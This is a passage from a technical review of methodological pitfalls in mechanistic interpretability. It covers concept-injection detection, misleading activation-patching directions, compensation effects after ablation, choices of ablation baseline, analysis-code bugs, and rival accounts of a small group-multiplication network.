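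But the transcript had also made the prompt much longer. When Lederman and Mahowald wrote equally long prompts about the model itself, detection at the early layers was also low. A short prompt about another model produced far more "yes" answers than the long one, though often fewer than the short prompt about the model itself. Prompt length therefore explains much of the original gap, and Lederman and Mahowald no longer have much confidence in their earlier interpretation.

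A model that detects that something is wrong, but not where, might answer "yes" both about itself and about another model, so a "yes" about another model isn't necessarily bias. Qwen's wrong guesses fit this possibility. When it reported a thought but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected.

### Evidence that goes beyond a bias

Macar and colleagues studied the mechanism, mostly in Gemma3-27B. One of their tests addresses the simplest kind of bias, in which some vectors happen to point in a direction w that promotes "yes". If so, injecting a vector v changes the logit by w · v and injecting −v changes it by −(w · v), so at most one of the two can make "yes" more likely. They took pairs of concepts that the model often detected and injected the difference between the two vectors in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions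 led to detection.

This rules out a single linear direction as the whole explanation, but a broad disturbance remains possible because v and −v have the same length and may disturb the model equally.

In their tests, the base version of Gemma, before post-training, reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and in about 40% of trials with one, so it could not detect injections. But a bias towards "yes" would have been easy to see from that starting rate, since a shift of 2 logits would have raised 42% to 84%. The rate didn't rise. Concept vectors therefore don't push every model towards "yes", though the post-trained model may respond differently.

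They also found features that promote "No" in the post-trained model and become less active under injection. Restoring the 200 strongest to their normal values during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Doing the same with the 200 features that most promote "Yes" made no clear difference. So the injection seems to produce detection by removing a default "No" rather than adding a "Yes".

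That is a real finding about the mechanism, but it doesn't show whether the mechanism is specific. Many of these features are active around negative answers to questions in general. If injection switches off a general "No", the model should also become less likely to answer "No" to other questions, which would be a bias towards "yes" with a known cause. Restoring the same features while a steered model answers questions about hands, or other questions it is unsure about, would test this.

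The case for separate mechanisms of detection and naming is stronger, because it comes close to a double dissociation. Restoring the "No" features cut detection by about three quarters, but the model's ability to name the concept, measured when the reply began with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Lederman and Mahowald found the opposite pattern in Qwen. When they stopped steering at the end of the prompt, the model mentioned the concept much less often at the later layers, while detection hardly changed. The case is weakened because the two results come from different models.

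Even a specific detection signal might be a response to anything unusual. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which models that reproduced the effect couldn't reliably tell an injection from a matched change to the input text. A model that recognised changes to its own activations should have been able to tell them apart.

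## Interventions that change the output by an unintended route

Researchers can identify the wrong mechanism even when a patch changes the output exactly as predicted and doesn't broadly damage the model. The patch may have opened a route from input to output that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs.

### A network with three hidden values

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network small enough to check by hand. From an input x it computes three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and then

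output = 2h₂ + h₃

Since h₂ is always 0, the output is always x, and it comes from h₃. The value h₁ also equals x, but it has no effect on the output.

Patching along a direction v of length 1 replaces only the part of the activation that lies along v. Patching from an input x′ into x gives

patched h = h + (v · h′ − v · h)v

Let v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, x = 1 and x′ = 5. The patch adds (2, 2, 0) to h = (1, 0, 1), which makes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This works for every pair of inputs:

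patched h = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), so output = (x′ − x) + x = x′

The value h₃ carries the input to the output, and v contains no part of h₃. A researcher who saw only this result would wrongly conclude that v carries the input to the output.

| Patched from 5 into 1 | Patched h | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ only | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ only | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ only | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
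| All three values | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The misleading direction is the sum of two directions, h₁ and h₂. The h₁ direction is **disconnected**: it varies with the input but can't affect the output. The h₂ direction is **dormant**: it could affect the output but hardly varies between ordinary inputs. Patching along either direction alone has little or no effect on the output. Patching along their sum takes the difference between the two inputs along h₁ and adds half of it along h₂, which can change the output.

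Testing the patch on new inputs would not reveal this, because the patch works equally well on them. Comparing it with random directions would not reveal it either, because they produce only a third of the patch's effect on average. One warning sign is that the patch sets h₂ to 2, a value that no input produces.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for such directions in GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification task, where the model should answer "Mary" instead of the repeated name, "John". In the circuit Wang and colleagues had already described for this task, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and "name mover" heads in later layers use that signal to attend to the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups but seemed to contribute little.

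They found directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. They trained one direction in the hidden activations of that MLP and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. Each patch came from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order, so a successful patch would make the model favour "John". The test sentences used names, objects, places and templates that were not in the training set.

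The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations, and a matrix maps them to the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space therefore can't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues split the learned direction into a part inside this disconnected space and a remainder, then patched along each separately. If the model uses a direction, patching along it should still work after the disconnected part is removed.

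No part of the residual stream is strictly disconnected. One analysis treated only the 192 dimensions that three name mover heads read as connected. This is a rough approximation, because other heads also read the stream.

| What they patched | Preference for "Mary" removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
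| MLP, all activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, all activations | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The middle column measures the preference as a difference in logits, so 100% would mean that the average difference had fallen to zero. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on its disconnected part. That single direction also appeared to matter far more than the whole layer, since patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect without its disconnected part, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as a success for DAS.

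The best evidence against the MLP direction comes from a null model in which random matrices replaced the MLP's weights. A search still found a direction, and patching along it had an even stronger effect, so such a patch doesn't work because of anything the MLP learned.

They expect the problem to be common. Suppose one head writes a signal to the residual stream and another reads it several layers later. Every MLP in between receives the signal in its input, so some of its disconnected directions will vary with the signal. Its output matrix can also typically produce any vector in the residual stream, so changing the activation along some hidden direction would write the signal. Both conditions for the problem can therefore hold even if the MLP plays no part in the task.

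#### Editing facts

The second test used 40 pairs of facts to study factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. For each pair, DAS learned a direction in an MLP that would, for instance, make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Patching along these directions had a strong effect, but removing their disconnected part eliminated it. Patching the entire MLP activation had almost no effect.

This matters for ROME, which edits a fact by making a small change to one MLP's output matrix. Hase and colleagues found that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that any patch along a single direction corresponds to an edit with the same effect on the MLP's output at that token. In layers 20 to 35, ROME's own edits also closely resembled an intervention along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention's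 score fell below 0.001, where 1 is complete success. A ROME edit may still be useful, but its success is not evidence that the fact was stored in that layer.

### The reply

Geiger, Wu and others, who had developed DAS, objected to the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) say that these directions are discoveries about how networks distribute information. Activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a good direction may have a disconnected part.

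They try to show this in the toy network. The h₃ direction is (0, 0, 1). Its disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8), and the remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along the remainder from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8, so the test rejects the h₃ direction, the only one that everybody accepts.

The definition of patching requires a vector of length 1, but that calculation uses a shorter one. After rescaling, the remainder is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along it gives 5, so h₃ passes the test. Because the toy network has only one output, the misleading direction has the same remainder and also passes. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test fails in the toy network, though not for the reason they give. In GPT-2 the remainder can point in any of 768 dimensions, so the test can be informative there.

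Their criticism of the experiments is stronger in one case than in the other. On the names task, GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the answers right and the patch flips 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that the logit measure can exaggerate a patch's effect. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of "Mary" from 50.5% to 50.25% removes half of the preference for that name but has no meaningful effect on the output.

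GPT-2 is much more confident than that, however, with an average logit difference of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that difference leaves odds of about 6 to 1. "Mary" remains the answer, but this is a large change for one direction in one layer, and three such contributions would flip the answer.

Wu and colleagues point out that each factual-recall direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. A direction then only has to make the model output "Rome", and such directions are probably easy to find. Testing on the training pair is a serious flaw if the aim is to show that DAS misleads researchers who use it properly. In the published version of their paper, which adds Geiger as an author, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say that the effect seems strongest when the method overfits a small dataset.

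#### What remains in dispute

Both sides agree on what the patches do. They disagree about whether the MLP contains the name signal when nobody intervenes. The output of the toy network can be rewritten as

output = (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃

On ordinary inputs, each of the three terms equals x, so the network computes x − x + x. Under this description, h₁ + h₂ is a real copy of the input that another copy cancels, and the patch changes only one of the two. This description is mathematically as correct as the original.

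Makelov and colleagues accept that both descriptions are possible, but think it unlikely that real MLPs are full of strong signals that cancel almost exactly. They also assume that heads and MLPs are sensible units for an explanation, and admit that their case is weaker otherwise. The result with random weights seems to favour their view, because a direction that can be found without the trained weights is poor evidence that training gave this MLP a role in the task. The weaker claim that the direction can control the output involves no illusion.

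The practical advice from Makelov and colleagues is less controversial. They recommend comparing the patch with one that omits the disconnected part and with a patch of the whole component. They also recommend checking which part of the direction distinguishes the inputs, searching in the residual stream where possible, and tracing which components write to and read from the direction.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

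The layer 8 MLP is not the only place where a learned direction has outperformed the state that contains it. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when this happens. If researchers split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole:

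effect of the part + effect of the rest ≈ effect of the whole

For the MLP, this gives 46.7 + rest ≈ −8, so the rest must push the answer back by about 55 points. A part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the rest opposes it, and a training objective that rewards larger effects favors such parts. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input. When they trained DAS to match that effect instead of rewarding larger ones, most of the excess disappeared across 14 models.

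They recommend reporting the effect of the whole state next to the effect of every learned direction. By this standard, even the successful residual-stream direction is somewhat inflated, since its effect is 140.7% and the whole state's is 123.6%. But a direction can mislead without exceeding the whole state's effect, as in the toy network, where the two effects are equal.

#### Routes that aren't dormant

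A patch can also mislead without a dormant direction. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" from the number of the subject. They add one neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so the model's behaviour is unchanged. Patching along a direction halfway between this neuron and the model's number direction nevertheless turns a difference in gender into a change in number. For example, patching from "the woman next to the counter" into "the man next to the counter" can push the verb towards "are", as if the model used gender to choose the verb.

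Here the number direction is active in ordinary use, but the link between the two is false. Sutter and colleagues report that DAS found such features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, when it could use linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. Their example also suggests testing the method, as a control, on a mechanism that the model is known not to have. If the method finds that mechanism anyway, its success on the mechanism of interest is little evidence that the model has it.

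Another approach is to check whether patched activations look normal. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes between harmless departures from normal activations and those that activate hidden pathways, which are inactive in normal use but can influence behaviour. A software library, *reward-lens* (2026), is designed to automate this distinction. It measures how far a patched activation is from the average, relative to the usual variation in each direction, and flags distances above 2.

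As described, that threshold looks far too low. For normally distributed activations with d dimensions, the typical distance is about √d, or about 28 for GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so the threshold would flag almost every ordinary activation. A better threshold would be based on the distances of unpatched activations. Even then, the check might miss the gender example, where both directions can stay within their normal ranges.

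### Components that look idle

Interventions can also make an important component look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues removed an attention layer from a language model and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so encourages redundancy.

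Suppose a head raises the logit of the right answer by 3, and removing it causes later heads to add 2 more than before. The ablation then lowers the logit by only 1. If the later heads compensated fully, the logit wouldn't change, and a researcher might conclude that the head does nothing.

The names circuit has backups of this kind. When researchers remove the three main name mover heads, eight other heads partly compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well different methods find these eight. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone gave an AUROC of 0.603, not much better than chance. A method that compares the intact model with one that lacks the three main heads reached 0.941. This method requires the main heads to be identified in advance, and the test covers only one familiar circuit.

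#### Repair without a backup

Removing a head can have a smaller effect than expected even if no other component changes what it writes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) recounts that Rushing and Nanda attribute part of self-repair to the step that rescales activations to a standard length. Suppose a vector extends 6 units towards the right answer and 8 at right angles to it, and one head wrote 3 of the 6. The vector's length is 10, so rescaling it to length 1 leaves 0.6 towards the answer. Without the head, the vector is (3, 8) and its length is about 8.5, so rescaling leaves 0.35 towards the answer, rather than the 0.30 it would leave if the length were still 10.

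*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that apparent repair is often due to opposition that existed before the ablation. Suppose a head adds 3 to the answer's logit and a later head always subtracts 40% of whatever the first one adds. Together they contribute 1.8. Removing the first head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 1.8 instead of 3. The 1.2 difference looks like repair, but there is no backup. In the names circuit, all seven heads that fitted the paper's predicted pattern provided this kind of opposition.

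Whole layers can also oppose each other in this way. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to partly reverse the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern emerged during training, and a layer corrected more when the layer before it contributed more. The pattern was absent in the other two families, including GPT-2, so it can't explain the results on the names circuit.

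Researchers can tell the two explanations apart by strengthening a component as well as removing it. A counterweight should then oppose the component more strongly, while a backup that responds only to a missing signal should not. Either way, a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component does nothing, and removing components in groups is a better test than removing them one at a time. Researchers must also decide how to divide credit among several components when any one of them would have been enough.

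### What to put in place of the removed activation

Removing an activation means replacing it with something, and the replacement affects the result. Suppose a head outputs 6 on sentences with a plural subject and 4 on those with a singular one, and the model's score rises by 1 for every unit. On a plural sentence, the three common methods give:

| Method | Replacement | Head's output | Change in score |
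|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0 | −6 |
| Mean ablation | Average over many prompts | 5 | −1 |
| Resample ablation | Value from a singular prompt | 4 | −2 |

An output of zero is an arbitrary value for the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, but zero ablation treats it as "no information". Most of the drop of 6 comes from removing a constant that is unrelated to number and that later layers have always received.

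Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only the variation. It assumes that the average is a neutral value the network can handle. But the head in this example never outputs its average, 5, so that value is unnatural too. The average also depends on which prompts are used to compute it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) repeats these objections but uses mean ablation anyway, partly because a stricter test was much harder to satisfy. The choice is understandable, but it leaves open how much the stricter test would have changed the conclusions.

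Resample ablation, which is activation patching from a different prompt, uses a value that the head actually produces. Researchers who use it assume that the other prompt differs only in the property under study. It also inserts evidence for the other answer, so its effect here is twice that of mean ablation. If researchers replace several activations with values from different prompts, the combination may never occur naturally even though each value does.

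#### How faithfulness scores depend on the choice

Faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. The usual formula, as in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), is

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

Suppose the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong answer's by 3.5 in the full model and by 2.8 in the circuit alone. If mean-ablating everything reduces this difference to 0, faithfulness is 2.8/3.5, or 80%. If the ablated values instead come from a prompt with the opposite answer, ablating everything gives −3.5, and faithfulness is (2.8 + 3.5)/(3.5 + 3.5), or 90%. This example keeps the circuit's score at 2.8 in both cases, but in practice it would usually change too.

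Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that existing faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in the ablation method. They conclude that a score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit, because the ablation determines what the circuit has to do. If the replacement values come from the same sentence with other names, they still carry information about grammar and topic, so the circuit only has to handle names. Zero ablation provides none of that information.

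The choice of output measure also affects how important a component appears. The same preference of 3.5 logits gives "Mary" a probability of 97.1% against "John". Removing a head that contributes 1 logit lowers this to 92.4%, while removing a head that subtracts 1 logit raises it only to 98.9%. The two heads are equally strong, but the second looks less than half as important when measured by probability, and a count of correct answers would miss both. The logit difference treats them equally, but Wu and colleagues warn that it can also make a trivial change look large.

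### Practice since 2025

*MIB* (2025) gave the field a common benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) cites it as the source of the standard procedure of replacing everything outside the circuit with activations from a counterfactual prompt and normalising the score as above. *MIB* concludes that attribution methods, which estimate the importance of components, are useful for finding circuits, and questions the value of SAEs for finding known variables. Using the same procedure makes methods comparable, but it doesn't show that the replacement values are the right ones.

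Papers still differ in which type of ablation they use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses mean ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses resample ablation and describes the resulting accuracy as an upper bound on what the circuit could do alone. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses zero ablation for its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation.

Repeating an ablation with different methods is probably the most useful habit to come out of the debate. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model learned from examples to add one to every sum. Removing a few attention heads made it give the ordinary sum every time, under zero ablation, mean ablation and a third method designed for the task. Such a consistent result is hard to attribute to the replacement value.

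Some results depend only partly on the choice of counterfactual. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) tried four kinds on models of protein sequences and found that the choice affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it revealed. That is reassuring for claims about which mechanism is at work, but a report of how many components such a circuit has should also state which counterfactual was used.

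## Errors in the analysis code

Bugs in interpretability code are hard to notice because the right output is usually unknown. If a model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, saving every layer's activations for one 200-token prompt produces about 26 million numbers. Nobody can tell by looking at them whether they come from the right layer. A probe also fits whatever vectors it receives, so a bug may lower its accuracy from 92% to 85% instead of causing a crash, and 85% still looks like a good result. Comparing the trained network with one that has random weights doesn't necessarily help, since the same faulty code runs on both.

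### Positions, padding and prompts

Suppose researchers look for induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, by giving a model N random tokens and then the same N tokens again. With N = 4:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | D | A | B | C | D |

When a sequence of N tokens is repeated, the token at position q in the second copy first occurred at q − N. An induction head should attend to the token after that first occurrence, at q − N + 1. In A B C D A B C D, counting from 0, it should attend from the second B (position 5) to the first C (position 2). Code that uses q − N measures attention to the first B instead. Some heads attend to earlier copies of the same token, so the code would still return heads with high scores, but they would be the wrong heads. A software test written with the same misunderstanding would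 not catch the error.

A position error affected one of the seven models in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026). The researchers appended a right or wrong answer, meant to be a single token, to each of 300 questions and recorded the activations at that token. Qwen2 1.5B's tokenizer split some answers into several tokens, so the code read the wrong position. Probes on this model scored 50%, while the best probes on the other six scored 74–85%. The model seemed too small for the task, but the researchers now consider that conclusion unsafe. Split answers may not fully explain the low score, because the researchers mention them only for financial and medical questions, and a third of the questions were about transport.

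Padding can make analysis code read the wrong token. Prompts in a batch need equal lengths, so the software adds filler tokens to the shorter ones. If it adds three to the end of a nine-token prompt, code that takes the last position gets a filler token. That token can attend to the text before it, so a probe trained on its activations may still beat chance, and the error can go unnoticed.

The first token can also distort an analysis. *Watch a Language Model Think*, a personal web page, reports that the deeper layers of the small model SmolLM2-135M put 50–80% of their attention on this token. Its activation vector can be unusual too. If it were 50 times as long as the others, it would dominate an average over a 20-token sentence, and the average would contain little information about the sentence.

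Chat models take input in a template whose markers show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. If the analysis code leaves the template out, the behaviour under study can disappear. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, it gave the wrong answer with the chat template but the right one in a simple format.

The prompt can also lack something the model needs. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied agents that ask unnecessary questions. In 45–67% of episodes across three models, the agent asked a reasonable question, received the answer and then asked again. The software had not shown the agent its earlier question. Adding that question to the prompt eliminated the repetition in both models retested, so looking for its cause in the weights would have been a mistake.

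### Layers, arithmetic and interventions

A saved list of activations often starts with the token embeddings, so the list for a 32-layer model has 33 entries. Entry 16 is then the output of the sixteenth layer, which is layer 15 if the code counts from 0. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a probe on the wrong layer may score almost the same.

Patching makes such a mismatch more serious. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* copied activations from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong one, one layer at a time, and measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery of the right answer's score. StableLM-2 1.6B averaged about 1 across all layers, including the first, and 1.38 on one group of questions. This model stores its layers under a different name from the others, so the code took activations from the wrong point and pasted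 nearly final activations into every layer. The paper excludes the model from its causal results.

#### A different activation function

In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, researchers used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 and score the descriptions. In August 2023, OpenAI disclosed an error in the project's code notes, which Ecosyste.ms' *Automated interpretability* reproduces. The researchers had run GPT-2 with a faster version of GELU, the function that turns a neuron's input into its activation. OpenAI does not name the version, but a common fast approximation is

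x / (1 + e^(−1.702x))

For an input of 2, this gives 1.936, while GPT-2's original function gives 1.955. Such differences can also build up from layer to layer.

In GPT-2 small, the median error in the activations was 0.009, but one in a thousand was off by more than 0.17. GELU's minimum is about −0.17, so the largest errors were as big as its whole negative range. The model behaved very similarly with both versions of GELU, so checking its output would not have revealed the problem. The descriptions may have changed little, since a small error rarely matters for a strongly active neuron, but OpenAI's note gives no corrected scores.

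Limited numerical precision can also erase small changes to activations. Between 256 and 512, the 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only even numbers. If one coordinate of an activation is 300 and steering adds 0.9 to it, the result rounds back to 300.

#### Interventions that never happen

Researchers usually intervene through a hook, a function that the software calls with a layer's output during each run. If the hook changes a copy of that output and doesn't return the copy, the model continues with the original. The experiment then seems to show that the component has no effect.

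A library update can also introduce errors into code that used to work. In version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began to return their activations directly, instead of as the first item in a tuple (a short list). Code that still took the first item would get the activations of the first prompt in the batch, with no error message. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) reports that this caused bugs in many interpretability experiments.

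A related failure in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* came from two sets of hooks that called each other. The program sometimes crashed and sometimes returned NaN ("not a number"). A comparison such as "NaN is greater than 3" counts as false, so a script that counts how often the right answer scores higher than the wrong one would report 0%, which looks like an ordinary negative result.

### Errors in training and scoring

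Zavattari and colleagues list five bugs in their project, two of which could have produced false conclusions. Both affected OLMo-3, an open-weight model. An older version of the code left one attention weight empty, so different prompts gave identical activations at the last token. That token is always the same formatting marker, and only attention can bring it information from the rest of the prompt. They caught this with a test that requires different prompts to give different activations.

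The other bug was in the code that ran the agent. It didn't stop generating text when the model ended its turn, so the label of the next speaker became part of the reply, and "ACTION: d1" turned into "ACTION: d1user". This made the unedited model look worse than it was, and so made every edit look better. Zavattari and colleagues noticed that the unedited model had behaved differently when they collected the original data, and they disclose that the bug favoured their method. After the repair, the two sets of results agreed to within 8 percentage points in all 13 comparisons. That is a loose standard, since a bug that shifted the results by 5 points could go unnoticed.

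They found a third bug partly by luck. Their software adjusted the model's weights in a way that changed its activations, but they had trained their SAE on activations from the unadjusted model. They discovered the mismatch when a reconstruction error of 8.65 prompted them to read the code. Fixing it lowered the error only to 8.58. The error would have been high even without the bug, because it was divided by the variation between prompts, which was small because the prompts came in nearly identical pairs. They never measured how much the bug had affected their later results.

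#### Two meanings of "explained variance"

Scores with the same name can have different definitions. The forum post *stefanhex s shortform* compared SAEs with K-means, a simple method that replaces each activation with the centre of the nearest cluster. The first version claimed that clustering explained up to 90% of the variance and that only SAEs with more than 100 active entries matched it. But the SAE scores came from a website that used a different definition of explained variance.

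The definition of variance explained can change the result considerably. Suppose two activations have squared distances from the mean of 100 and 1, and squared reconstruction errors of 10 and 0.9. Summing the errors and the squared distances before dividing gives 1 − 10.9/101, or 89% explained. Scoring each activation separately gives 90% and 10%, an average of 50%.

Another researcher tried to reproduce the result and got only 60%, or 72% with stefanhex's formula. With the same definition for all the methods, clustering explained 72–87%, about as much as basic SAEs and less than better ones. stefanhex withdrew the original claim and now regards the result as evidence neither for nor against SAEs.

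#### A bug that helped

SAEs often have dead entries, which are never active. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024) introduced "ghost grads", an extra training signal that pushes dead entries towards whatever the SAE is failing to reconstruct. This reportedly worked significantly better than the previous method, which reset dead entries during training.

In February, Anthropic reported that a bug had marked every entry as dead at the start of training, so all of them had received the extra signal. Removing the bug made the training loss worse, so those runs had succeeded partly because of something the published method didn't include. By March, after further bug fixes and other changes, Anthropic no longer saw meaningful gains from several of its earlier improvements, which suggests that an improvement measured with one version of the training code may not carry over to the next.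 Both earlier posts now refer readers to the March update for Anthropic's revised view of ghost grads.

### Checks with known answers

Researchers usually don't know the right result of their experiment, but they can run the same code on cases where they do:

| Error | Patch a run with itself | Replace everything | Plant a mechanism | Use a second implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intervention never happens | Misses | Catches | Catches | Catches |
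| Source and target layers differ | Catches | Catches | Usually catches | Catches |
| Source and target are both one layer off | Misses | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| Wrong chat template | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches if it builds prompts separately |
| Wrong activation function | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches if it uses the original function |

**Self-patching.** Patching a run with its own saved activations should change nothing, apart from tiny rounding differences. This test would have exposed the StableLM-2 bug, because pasting activations from late in the computation into the first layer would have changed the output. The test can't detect a patch that is never applied, since that also leaves the output unchanged.

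**Full patching** replaces a layer's activations at every position with those from another prompt of the same length. The output should then match the other prompt's output. This test catches patches that the code never applies. It can't show that the code patches the right layer, because a full patch at any layer gives the same result. It also can't detect when a patch meant for one attention head is applied to the neighbouring head.

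A full patch at the first layer replaces everything that enters it, which amounts to changing the prompt. The later layers then compute the other answer as usual, so the recovery should be exactly 1. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* is therefore wrong to treat full recovery from the first layer as impossible for a valid patch. The recovery of 1.38 is better evidence of a bug, because it is above 1.

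The same reasoning casts doubt on the results that the researchers kept. As they describe the experiment, the two prompts differ only in the answer token at the end. Patching that position should give a recovery of 1 at every layer, and patching only the earlier positions, where the runs are identical, should give 0. In the middle layers of LLaMA-2 13B, recovery averaged −0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.97 across questions, which fits neither case, so their conclusion that no single layer restores the right answer needs the same check.

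**Planted mechanisms.** To test probing code, researchers can add a fixed vector at layer 10 in half of the prompts and train probes to tell which half. The probes should be at chance before layer 10 and nearly perfect at that layer. To test circuit-finding code, they can use the trained transformers in *InterpBench* (2024), which come with a list of the connections in each known circuit, much like the compiled networks that Shi and colleagues used. But a planted mechanism may be easier to find than a natural one, and success on one model doesn't test code that runs only on another. For example, a test on Llama would have missed the StableLM-2 bug.

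The reverse test is to run the analysis where there is nothing to find. Zavattari and colleagues gave their models pairs of prompts that differed only after the request. Activations at the end of the request cannot depend on later text, so a probe that distinguished the two prompts there would have indicated a bug in the code.

**Second implementations.** Comparing activations with those from the original model code would have exposed the GELU error, and an attempted replication exposed the problem with explained variance. Dumas warns that libraries that rebuild models from scratch can differ numerically from the originals, so researchers need to decide in advance how much disagreement to accept.

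Agreement between two implementations is weaker evidence that they are correct when both follow the same faulty description. *Dictionary Learning Optimization Techniques* (Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues) originally gave the range for an SAE's random starting weights as ±1/n instead of ±1/√n, where n is the input dimension. For n = 4,096, two teams that followed the text would both have started with weights 64 times too small, and their results could have matched.

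## Several explanations that fit the same evidence

Even with correct code, researchers can end up with more than one explanation. Suppose they find an SAE entry that is active on "not", "never" and "without", and call it the negation feature. Joshi and colleagues point out that a good description predicts when a feature is active on new text, but does not confirm the feature's causal role. Once the name is in use, though, it is easy to treat it as the feature's function. If the researchers then remove the feature from the activations, they can fit any result into the story:

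| Result of the removal | Explanation |
|---|---|
| The model gets worse at negated sentences | The feature handles negation |
| Nothing changes | Another component took over |
| The model gets worse at many tasks | Many tasks involve negation |

Any of these explanations could be true, since networks do sometimes compensate for a missing part. But no result could have counted against the name. How strongly a result supports a hypothesis depends on the ratio

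probability of the result if the hypothesis is true / probability of the result if it is false

If researchers count all three results as support, they will find support whether or not the feature handles negation. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the experiment is uninformative. Suppose they instead predict beforehand a drop of at least 20 points on negated sentences and less than 5 on others. If this pattern has an 80% chance of appearing when the feature handles negation and a 10% chance when it doesn't, seeing it gives a likelihood ratio of 8.

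### Two accounts of one small network

Two careful accounts of the same kind of network disagree widely, even though the networks are small enough to study completely. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on group multiplication, where two operations combine into one. Their main example amounts to shuffling five cards, which can be done in 120 ways. The network receives two shuffles, x and y, and has to name the single shuffle xy that has the same effect as doing y and then x. It has one hidden layer of 128 neurons, scores each of the 120 possible answers, and gets practically all 14,400 pairs right.

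Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Representation theory, a branch of mathematics, gives each shuffle x a matrix ρ(x) such that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). On their account, the network looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them, and scores each possible answer z by

score of z = trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹)

where z⁻¹ undoes z, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the 4×4 matrices that the main network mostly used, this trace equals the number of cards that xy and z send to the same place, minus 1. The right answer scores 4 and no other answer scores more than 2.

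The evidence looked strong. Traces for just two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores, and Chughtai and colleagues recovered the product matrices from the hidden neurons almost exactly. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the 4×4 product raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the loss from random guessing (ln 120 ≈ 4.8). Removing activity that matched neither set's product made no difference. The team found the same pattern in networks trained on seven groups.

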